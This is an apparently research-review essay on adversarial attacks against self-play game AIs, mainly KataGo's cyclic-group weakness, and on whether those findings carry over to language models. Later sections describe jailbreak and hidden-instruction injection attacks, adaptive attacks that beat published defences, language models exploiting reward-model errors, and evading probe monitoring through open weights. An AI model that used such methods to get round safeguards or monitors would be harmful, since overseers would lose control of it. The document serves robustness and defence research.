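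Even ten features with three options each would give 59,049 combinations. According to KataGo's website, volunteers recently contributed about 133,000 training games in a week. If three in a thousand of those games start from a ring position, about 400 games a week are available to cover all the combinations.

Wu thinks the network applies too little of what it learns from ordinary fights to rings. In his view, many flaws remain, and an adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance, then stops searching because it is already winning. This view explains why a defence against one attack can work almost perfectly but barely hinder the next adversary.

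Wu's argument doesn't settle which reading is right, because that depends on how much a network can learn from each example. If it needs separate training for most combinations, nine rounds or even nine hundred won't be enough. But if a few dozen varied attacks would teach it the general idea, the experiment may have been too small. The improvement from V1 to V4 against an unfamiliar attack gives the optimistic reading some support, but the plateau afterwards is a bad sign for this method. More of the same training looks unlikely to be enough unless the attacks become much more varied.

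Making programs stronger through ordinary self-play doesn't seem to help either. Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer and, for comparison, a small convolutional network. Both became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early in training, and the vulnerability grew as the programs became stronger.

Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks. Finding attacks takes too long, so they recommend looking for faster methods. One possibility is to search for disturbances inside the network that make it fail, without training an adversary that can cause the failure in a real game. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack. This would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, since all the adversaries so far have trained against a frozen victim. But the protection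 would depend on continued learning, so it would not provide a finished program that anyone could download and trust.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against any of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so their resistance to an adaptive attack is unknown. The most recent network with a published test, from May 2024, lost 56% of its games to the big adversary at 65,536 visits. KataGo was already releasing a larger and stronger network design that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because their modified version of the software couldn't run it without extra engineering work.

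The newer networks are stronger at ordinary Go, but their ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, and they warn that the ratings may still be slightly inflated. No opponent in the pool has trained specifically to exploit KataGo, so the ratings are almost no evidence of how well the networks handle rings.

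The best recent evidence is Wu's own account in the interview Go Magic published in March 2026. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. Go Magic adapted the interview from an undated conversation, so his remarks may not cover the latest networks.

The current networks would likely beat the published adversaries most of the time, because they have trained for years on positions like these. They would probably still lose to a new adversary, since every defended network that researchers have properly attacked has lost to one. Testing this should not take a prohibitive amount of compute. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days starting from an older adversary, although the larger networks would make each training game slower.

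## Experiments that train against a wider range of opponents

If blind spots survive because a self-play program's only opponent shares its mistakes, training against a wider range of opponents should help remove them.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much agents depend on a familiar opponent. They trained pairs of agents together in laser tag, where each player scores by hitting the other with a beam of light. They then matched agents from different training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. The two players' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest, even though no agent had been trained to exploit another's weaknesses. In a game about collecting apples the score barely changed, so the problem depends on the game.

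### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start with a small set of policies, such as one that plays at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in its own right and solve it, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

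Several older methods follow the same steps but differ in step 3. Fictitious play gives equal probability to every past policy. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the table and also computes exact best responses in step 4.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. Each round either adds a strategy that beats the current mixture or finds none, in which case the mixture is unexploitable. In the worst case the algorithm has to add every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

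The earlier four-strategy game shows how this can fix a blind spot. Suppose double oracle starts with C and adds A, which beats C. The solution is now to play A every time, and the best response to that is X. With A, C and X in the set, the solution is to play each a third of the time. B wins 1/3 of a point per game against this mixture, so the algorithm adds B. The new solution is to play A, B and X equally often. No strategy beats this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

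This works only because an exact best response is chosen from all strategies, including X. PSRO has to train its best responses, and if training doesn't find X, the algorithm settles on A and its table of results shows no weakness. A less thorough search for a best response to KataGo could easily have missed the ring attack.

Lanctot and colleagues also note that a policy trained against an equilibrium mixture may play badly in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every policy in the set a minimum probability, even if the equilibrium would never use it. This keeps weak opponents in training, but only those the algorithm has already found.

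A faster parallel version of PSRO reduced the loss from swapping partners in laser tag to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. The results were less clear in Leduc poker, a tiny six-card game. PSRO and its parallel version improved faster at first than a neural-network form of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. PSRO won more from fixed, weaker opponents, so its more diverse training seems to have helped it punish mistakes more than it helped it avoid being exploited.

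Later work has improved step 3. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a version of PSRO with a solver that a language model found through search. It was among the best methods in several small games and brought exploitability below 0.001 in three-player Kuhn poker. But the tests computed every best response exactly, so they provide little evidence about step 4, which is the harder step in a game like Go.

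### An attacker that gave up too easily

*Learning to Contest* (2026) includes an example of a trained best response missing a weakness. Its agents must share a contested resource. An exploitability score of 1 means a selfish agent gets no more than its fair share, and a score of 6 means nothing restrains the agent.

Some agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters. They scored between 1.20 and 1.51 against a new selfish agent trained as a best response, while agents that had trained against a single fixed opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24, so the pool appeared to help a lot.

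However, when competition was most intense, a simple opponent that always claimed the resource took more from the pool-trained agents than the trained attacker did. The agents could deter the trained attacker but not the simple one. A true best response would have done at least as well as this simple rule, so the low scores were partly due to a poor attacker.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, trained in a league that included agents whose job was to find weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* describes its three types of agent:

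- Main agents train against themselves and against earlier versions of everyone in the league.
- Main exploiters train to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all the earlier agents, so they can find weaknesses that much of the league shares.

An exploiter can be useful to the main agents even if, like KataGo's adversary, it isn't a good all-round player.

The league also has to decide who plays whom. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary fictitious self-play wastes time on past versions that are far too weak or too strong to teach the agent much. AlphaStar used a prioritised form that favours difficult opponents. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, give a simple rule of this kind, which they used to choose among a video game's built-in characters:

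chance of facing an opponent ∝ 1 − (the agent's win rate against it)

An agent that wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three opponents would play them about 7%, 33% and 60% of the time. The rule is sensible, but it can only redistribute games among existing opponents.

MaNa's live win over a prototype is weak evidence about how well the league worked. Training a new exploiter after the league has finished is a more direct test.

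### A new exploiter in Street Fighter

Li and colleagues ran that test in Street Fighter II, using their own implementation of a league. Their agents saw only the screen and played Ryu against Ryu, with separate agents for the left and right sides. The comparison in the 2026 dissertation *Reinforcement Learning* originally comes from this experiment.

During training, the league seemed to work as intended. In one snapshot, a main exploiter beat every saved earlier version of the opposing main agent, but the current version beat that exploiter and nearly every other agent on the exploiter's side.

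Li and colleagues then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the left-side agent and the second for the right. In independent learning, two agents simply train against each other, and in the two-speed version, one learns much more slowly than the other.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | New exploiter wins |
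|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The left-side league agent was rated 600 Elo points above its counterpart from independent learning, which predicts a win rate of about 97% between them. The new exploiter beat the two agents almost equally often, 94% and 96% of the time, a difference within the variation between training runs. The league used about 14 times as many training steps as independent learning and produced a much stronger player that was still extremely exploitable.

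People could beat these agents too. A defensive posture with well-timed low kicks worked fairly consistently.

None of the agents was close to superhuman. The game's own computer-controlled opponents were rated 1395 and 1541, higher than most of the agents, so a stronger league might be harder to exploit. The exploiter's final win rate also doesn't show how long it had to train, and a league could be useful if it made attacks take much longer to train.

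### What a larger population buys

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, directly measured how much effort an attack takes. They trained a main agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that had the same design and goal and differed only in their random seeds. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents.

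Every agent trained for 25 million steps, so the whole process took n + 1 times as many steps as training the protagonist alone. Czempin and Gleave then trained new adversaries against the finished protagonist for up to 50 million steps.

In a zero-sum version of laser tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform a self-play agent. Training the agent against larger populations of opponents generally raised this number, and with 80 opponents it almost doubled. This defense took about two billion extra steps and added at most about 15 million to the adversary's training. Each increase in population size helped less than the one before, and the adversaries still eventually won.

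By another measure, self-play looked safer. Adversaries that kept training against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, while those attacking the population-trained agents kept improving. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was unstable. The self-play agents also varied widely in robustness, and some were hard to attack.

The other game was Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. At first the researchers couldn't find an adversarial policy. They then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but with 50 possible messages an adversary could confuse its victim. Training against a population of two opponents helped a lot, and using 4, 8 or 16 added little. An adversary needed at least as much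 training as its victim to do better than an ordinary opponent, and even with twice as much it wasn't especially strong.

Czempin and Gleave argue that the required population size may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. That would be good news for Go, but the evidence comes from only two small games. They also suggest that defenders can limit how often outsiders query a program, which would make even a modest increase in the effort an attack requires useful. Query limits wouldn't help KataGo, because anyone can download it.

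The kind of opponent probably matters more than the number of opponents. Go programs trained independently of KataGo also misjudge rings, so a population of ordinary self-play programs would probably share the blind spot. Czempin and Gleave's opponents are more promising because each one trains specifically to beat the protagonist.

### DeepNash and the search for an equilibrium

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, changes how the agent learns from self-play instead of adding opponents. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Because the pieces' identities are hidden, a good player has to be unpredictable, and ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it.

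Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, prevent the circling by tying the program to a reference policy. Their method repeats three steps. It first changes the reward for playing action a against the opponent's action b:

new reward = r(a, b) − η × log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η × log[σ(b) / σ_ref(b)]

Here π and σ are the two players' current policies, π_ref and σ_ref are their reference policies, and η sets how strongly each policy is tied to its reference. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains reward when its opponent does the same.

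Next, the players learn in this altered game. Each action becomes more likely if it does better than the player's average and less likely if it does worse:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − average Q]

where Q(a) is the expected reward for action a. Thanks to the altered reward, this process settles at a single point. Finally, the policies at that point become the new reference policies, and the steps repeat.

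Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and η is 0.2. After one round, the player who wants the coins to match chooses heads 89.6% of the time, and the other player 26.3%. The most an opponent can win per game falls from 0.998 against either player to 0.792 against the first and 0.474 against the second. Further rounds bring both players towards 50%. Unlike in fictitious play, the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so there is no need to store and average the old ones.

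The convergence proof assumes that each round reaches its fixed point exactly. In full Stratego, a neural network only approximates that point in a set number of learning steps.

Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash reaches an approximate equilibrium and is robust against opponents who try to exploit it. But they don't report its exploitability in the full game, because they consider estimating a best response computationally intractable. Instead they report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. These results are impressive, but KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was even better. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of DeepNash would have given a lower bound on its exploitability.

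Self-play also seems to have left some weaknesses unmeasured. The network gave small probabilities to terrible moves, and an opponent who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until the network played one of them. With a 0.1% chance of a blunder on each turn, a player would blunder at least once in 63% of games lasting 1,000 turns. The researchers reduced the problem by removing moves with a probability below 3%.

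Vincent de Boer, a former Stratego world champion who worked on the project, found other obvious mistakes. The researchers added a rule for remembering what an opponent's earlier choices had revealed, and a two-move lookahead to catch some of these mistakes. Neither change significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy without them, though both seemed to prevent mistakes seen in games against people. A developer who judged changes only by self-play results would have had no reason to keep them.

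Agents are still difficult to evaluate in large games. In games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, Fan and Farina reduced it by more than 15% compared with other methods. In Texas hold'em, they report beating Slumbot, but an earlier version of Slumbot was highly exploitable.

### Deliberately bad opponents

KataGo's adversary plays like a novice, so practice against bad players might help. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent against a league, its own past versions and a set of hand-written players with obvious flaws. In Leduc poker, one of the hand-written players raises 95% of the time, another folds 95% of the time, and another always calls. The agent also sees a record of the hands it has already played against its current opponent.

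The agent trained by Murgoci and colleagues won about 1.10 big blinds a hand from the flawed players in its training and 1.16 from twelve new ones. An agent trained only in a league won about half as much from the same training players. The first agent's winnings also fell by about half when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, because it had learned to recognise an opponent's habits during a session and adjust.

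The new players were mostly variations on familiar types, such as a slightly less aggressive player, so they weren't a hard test of generalisation. They also weren't trying to exploit the agent. The agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy, but that doesn't show it is hard to exploit. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even on average against an equilibrium policy, but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper. Murgoci and colleagues didn't train an exploiter against their agent, so its robustness remains unclear.

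Hand-written bad players are a limited defence because their designers have to think of the right kind of bad play. A merely weak player would rarely build the trap that beats KataGo. The memory may be more useful, because KataGo will fall for the same trap in game after game, whereas an agent that remembered its last ten losses might start to avoid the trap without retraining. But an attacker could adapt too, and Murgoci and colleagues didn't test that.

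### Starting from more positions

Another way to broaden training is to keep the same opponent but start some games in the middle. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, take these positions from recorded games. They choose each starting position from

(1 − β) × normal starts + β × recorded positions

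where β is the share of games that start from a recording. The recorded players need to be competent enough to reach interesting situations, but they don't need to play well strategically. The agent learns what to do next for itself.

Lanier and colleagues tested this in modified versions of simple games such as Kuhn poker, in which an agent must walk across a grid to make each move. The walking makes the games long and hard to explore, but researchers can still calculate exploitability exactly. With the same amount of computation, starting from recorded positions let agents reach low exploitability in games that were much harder to explore.

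The method can cause problems in games with hidden information. Suppose the recorded poker players bet only with strong cards. In games that start just after a recorded bet, the bettor always has a strong hand, so the agent may learn to fold too often against opponents who bluff. Lanier and colleagues give the network an input that indicates whether each game began normally or from a recording, so it can learn different behaviour for each. In testing, they set this input to "normal".

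Go doesn't have this problem because it has no hidden information, and KataGo's defence against the cyclic attack already uses the same basic method. In the earlier hypothetical example, one in ten million training positions was dangerous. If one game in a thousand started from such a position and games lasted 200 moves, dangerous positions would be at least 50 times as common.

### Opponents or positions?

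Adding positions to training is much more efficient if you already know which ones matter. The program doesn't have to wait for an opponent to reach them, and it practises both attack and defence. But somebody has to supply the positions, and records of skilled human play would be a poor source because large rings rarely occur in them. Both sides may also keep misjudging a new position in the same way. Starting close to the capture reduces that risk, since the result of the game soon reveals the mistake.

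An adversary can find positions that nobody thought to include, but it usually finds one weakness and keeps using it. The nine adversaries that attacked rings in Tseng and colleagues' retraining experiment did this.

The two methods work well together, since adversaries find the positions and the agent then practises them in self-play. KataGo's developers have combined them this way, but a later adversary still beat the updated network. Better coverage probably requires many adversaries that start from different places and are rewarded for finding different weaknesses.

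None of the population experiments above used a superhuman Go program. The closest experiment that did is Tseng and colleagues' retraining experiment, which resembles PSRO with the opponent mixture set by hand. Its adversaries came one after another from a single lineage, so it provides little evidence about training against a broad population.

Training a broad population of adversaries would take a lot of compute. If each adversary used as much as the original cyclic one, training 80 would take about 11 times as much compute as training the KataGo network it attacked, and training 20 would take nearly three times as much. These figures don't include retraining KataGo. Starting new adversaries from existing ones would reduce the compute needed, but would also make them more likely to find the same weaknesses.

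## Whether the findings carry over to language models and other systems

The researchers who attacked KataGo also wanted to learn about AI systems in general. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if developers can't make far superhuman programs robust in a game as self-contained as Go, they will probably find it even harder to do so in open-ended, real-world settings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had already advised in 2023 against using AI in any security-critical setting for now.

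This inference only works if Go really is an easy case. Tseng and colleagues give four reasons to think so:

1. Go programs are far better than people on average, whereas image and language models in 2024 often struggled to match them.
2. The attacker has only a limited number of legal moves each turn.
3. Go is zero-sum, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary performance to become robust.
4. Researchers had a clear first target in the cyclic attack, which a novice can learn to stop.

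### Is Go an easy case?

Superhuman skill is the weakest of these reasons, because the Go experiments don't suggest that skill protects a program. The networks that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as they grew stronger. If skill doesn't help, KataGo's failure isn't evidence that less skilled systems will do worse. But the failure does undermine the hope that language models will become robust just by becoming more capable.

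An attack's success depends more on how many of the available options cause a failure, and how easily the attacker can find one, than on the total number of options. An attacker has fewer options in Go than against a language model over the same number of steps. Ten moves on an empty board allow at most about 10^26 sequences, while ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10^47. But nobody can search either set exhaustively, and an attacker in Go often makes over 100 moves in a game.

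A language model that refuses every suspicious request will also refuse many harmless ones. Go has the advantage of not involving this trade-off. But a language model can decline a harmful request, which is nearly always safe, whereas KataGo has to play on from whatever position its opponent has set up.

A game of Go also has an unambiguous winner, but a person or another model has to judge whether a language model's answer was harmful, and that judge can be wrong. This makes robustness harder to train and measure in language models.

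Go is therefore easier in some ways and harder in others, and the inference is only suggestive. Tests on other systems are better evidence.

### When one model trains against another

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave made a separate argument about the common practice of training one model with the help of another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Any answer that the reward model overrates earns the main model extra reward, so training tends to find the reward model's errors.

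Training a language model against a reward model is very close to victim-play, with the reward model as the victim. The reward model can be accurate on the answers it learned from and badly wrong about the ones the language model drifts towards. Developers often penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which reduces the problem but also limits what the model can learn.

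Gleave rates the risk as high for training on a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He rates it as low to medium for imitating human examples, because imitation gives a model little incentive to fool a helper, but he expects imitation to reach only about human performance. He gives the same rating to tools that only audit a finished model, though some pressure to fool the audit arises if developers use it to decide whether to change or stop a training run.

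These ratings are subjective, and the argument depends heavily on whether people can spot the errors. If people keep rating the main model's latest answers, the reward model can learn that the overrated ones are bad. The main drawback may then be that developers need more human ratings. KataGo received no such correction, because it stayed frozen while the adversary trained. The argument is more worrying for tasks that people can't check, because nobody would notice that the reward model needed correcting.

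### Training attackers and defenders together

Language-model defences often look much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences and two models when the attacker could try again. On one model, switching from the fixed to the adaptive test reversed the ranking of two defences.

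Co-training is meant to fix this by letting the attacker change while the defender learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to get it past the defender, or a harmless one so that it looks harmful. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten request. A separate model judges the exchange, and the defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests.

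Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe at a Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always guarantee an average of at least zero. If the defender scored below zero on some prompt, the attacker could use that prompt every time and push the average below zero, which can't happen at an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, which was also the problem with applying the self-play theorems to KataGo. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, which is a model that could be wrong.

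The table shows how successful outside attack methods were against three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, before and after co-training. These methods adjust their attempts to the target. Model size is given in parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training.

| Model size | Multi-turn conversation | Repeated rewording | Automated optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
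| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every attack's success rate fell, so some of what the defender learned carried over to unfamiliar attackers. But the multi-turn attack still succeeded most of the time. Each training game consists of one request and one reply, so a long conversation is well outside the defender's training. None of the three methods trains a new attacker model against the finished defender, and KataGo's defended networks failed that kind of test.

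Co-training also did better than training on a fixed set of attacks, though not on every benchmark. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter model failed 74% of the time at first, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after co-training. On another benchmark, the two kinds of training did equally well.

The best result for co-training comes from *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to protect agents (language models that use tools) from instructions that an attacker hides in the material they read. Over ten rounds, an attacker searched for hidden instructions that still worked and the defender trained on them. Attack success on the main benchmark fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. This didn't come from completing fewer tasks, since the agent completed 78% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, up from 63%. A rival defence reduced attack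 success to 4.6%, but the agent using it completed only 27% of those tasks.

Yang and colleagues then tested the agent, without retraining it, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence being tested. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in one set and 12.4% in the other, less often than against any of the other defences they compared. This is a much better result than for KataGo's defended networks, but both sets use the same benchmark as the training, so only the attacks were new. A 12.4% success rate could still be serious for an agent with access to a bank account, because an attacker with ten independent chances would succeed at least once about 73% of the time.

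Their other experiments show why the attacker and the defender both need to change. When the attacks were held fixed, the defender cut their success rate below 5% within three rounds and then had little left to learn. On the main benchmark, it ended up more than twice as vulnerable as the co-trained version (9.7% against 4.2%). When the defender was frozen instead, the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

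### Attackers that keep repeating themselves

A co-trained defender practises only against the attacks that its training partner, the attacker, finds. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that their co-trained defenders were competitive on standard safety tests, but that the variety of attacks collapsed during training. Two recent techniques for preventing this collapse didn't solve it. The researchers warn that the defender may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

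Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, investigated why attacks become less varied. In each of 24 rounds, an attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and training reinforced the ones that succeeded. Tava measured variety by using another model to compare the meanings of attacks on the same goal.

After 12 rounds, the attacker kept 89% of its original variety if the defender was also learning, but only 50% if the defender was frozen. After 24 rounds, the figures were 55% and 52%, so a learning defender had delayed the loss of variety but not prevented it. By then, over 80% of the attacks in both runs started with the same four words.

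Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, even against the frozen defender. An attacker rewarded only for success will drift towards them. Tava ran each condition only once, and the attacks also got longer, which explains part of the measured drop. Still, this drift is a plausible explanation for why all nine adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' retraining experiment kept attacking rings.

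Liu and colleagues found that co-training did preserve variety. Their co-trained attacker never used one tactic for more than 30% of its attacks, while an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic for 86%. The difference from Tava's result may arise because Liu and colleagues drew on 26,000 requests and rewarded the attacker for preserving each request's intent. Variety was lowest when they removed the private reasoning before each attack.

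### Model size and the cost of an attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger models are harder to attack. The team, which included Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave from the Go studies, tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack uses the model's weights and adds a few tokens to the end of the input, so it requires more access than the attackers in Go had.

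Making models larger, with no other change, helped on some tasks and not on others. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model failed almost every time under attack and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, one model was over 50 times larger than another but failed more often. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

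Adversarial training helped much more reliably. Five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But attackers could also spend more compute. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2% success rate against the compute D spent on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1

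If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by only about 41%. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, so if the trend continues, attacks could eventually require more compute than defence. This extrapolation is more hopeful than anything in the Go results.

The defence also had trouble with small changes in where the attack text was placed. After training on text added at the end of the input, larger models mostly resisted similar text inserted 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted it at the beginning. Similarly, KataGo learned to defend against one kind of ring and lost to another.

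The models these researchers trained to resist attacks had at most 14 billion parameters and were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The results are therefore better evidence about the training methods than about how easily someone could attack a current commercial model.

### A quantum decoder and two robots

Similar patterns appear in systems that have little in common with Go. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a neural network that detects errors in a quantum computer from a set of measurements. The network was trained on labelled experimental data, without self-play. An attacker learned to change its output from "no error" to "error" 91.2% of the time, usually by flipping one measurement. Retraining cut this to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different measurement to exploit.

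This evidence is weaker than it looks. The network's input has only eight bits, so flipping one produces another of the 256 possible inputs. "Error" might be the correct answer for that new input, in which case the network hasn't made a mistake. Ikeda also doesn't report the new attacker's overall success rate, so the retrained network may have been much safer even though it still had a weak point.

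In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write attack and defence programs for simulated robots. Over eight generations, each side could read the programs its opponent had just used and revise its own. In the driving task, all five attacks in the second generation stopped the car from reaching its goal in time. The defender added a recovery program, and in the third generation the car reached its goal all five times. In the fourth, one attack made the recovery program switch itself off, and the car crashed.

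Across all 40 driving matches, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times. The defence for a walking humanoid robot did worse. Against the attacks that worked on the undefended robot, the defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 trials.

Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing new defences against past attacks, much as Cliff and Miller suggested for simulated pursuers and evaders. Their study shows that an attacker can turn a defence into a new weakness even when both sides are ordinary programs that an engineer could read. Each task had only one eight-generation run, so the study can't show how often a new defence undoes an old one.

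### Reasons to expect better outside Go

Unlike KataGo, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any self-play, so they are less likely to miss whole classes of situations just because two copies share a habit. But human data only helps if it contains the right examples. Large rings are rare in human games too, and the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games still usually lost to the cyclic attack.

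A blind spot may also be unusually harmful in Go, because one misjudged group can lose the whole game and the opponent has hundreds of moves in which to build it. Many everyday uses of AI have no determined opponent, and a person can often correct a mistake before it does much damage. Correction is harder when an agent acts quickly or can't undo what it has done.

Developers can also monitor the systems they run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes doing this with probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Monitoring won't catch everything, and the paper acknowledges that adaptive attacks get past most existing safeguards. But someone attacking a hosted model has to practise where the developer can see repeated failures, block the account and train against whatever worked. Nobody could interfere with KataGo's adversary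 while it practised. In Go, learning to stop a known attack also took far less compute than finding it, which favours a developer who sees attacks early.

These advantages mostly disappear once a developer releases a model's weights. An attacker can then practise in private on a copy that the developer can't monitor or update. The attack may also work on similar models that the developer does monitor. Pelrine showed this kind of transfer in Go when he beat Leela Zero with a strategy developed against KataGo.
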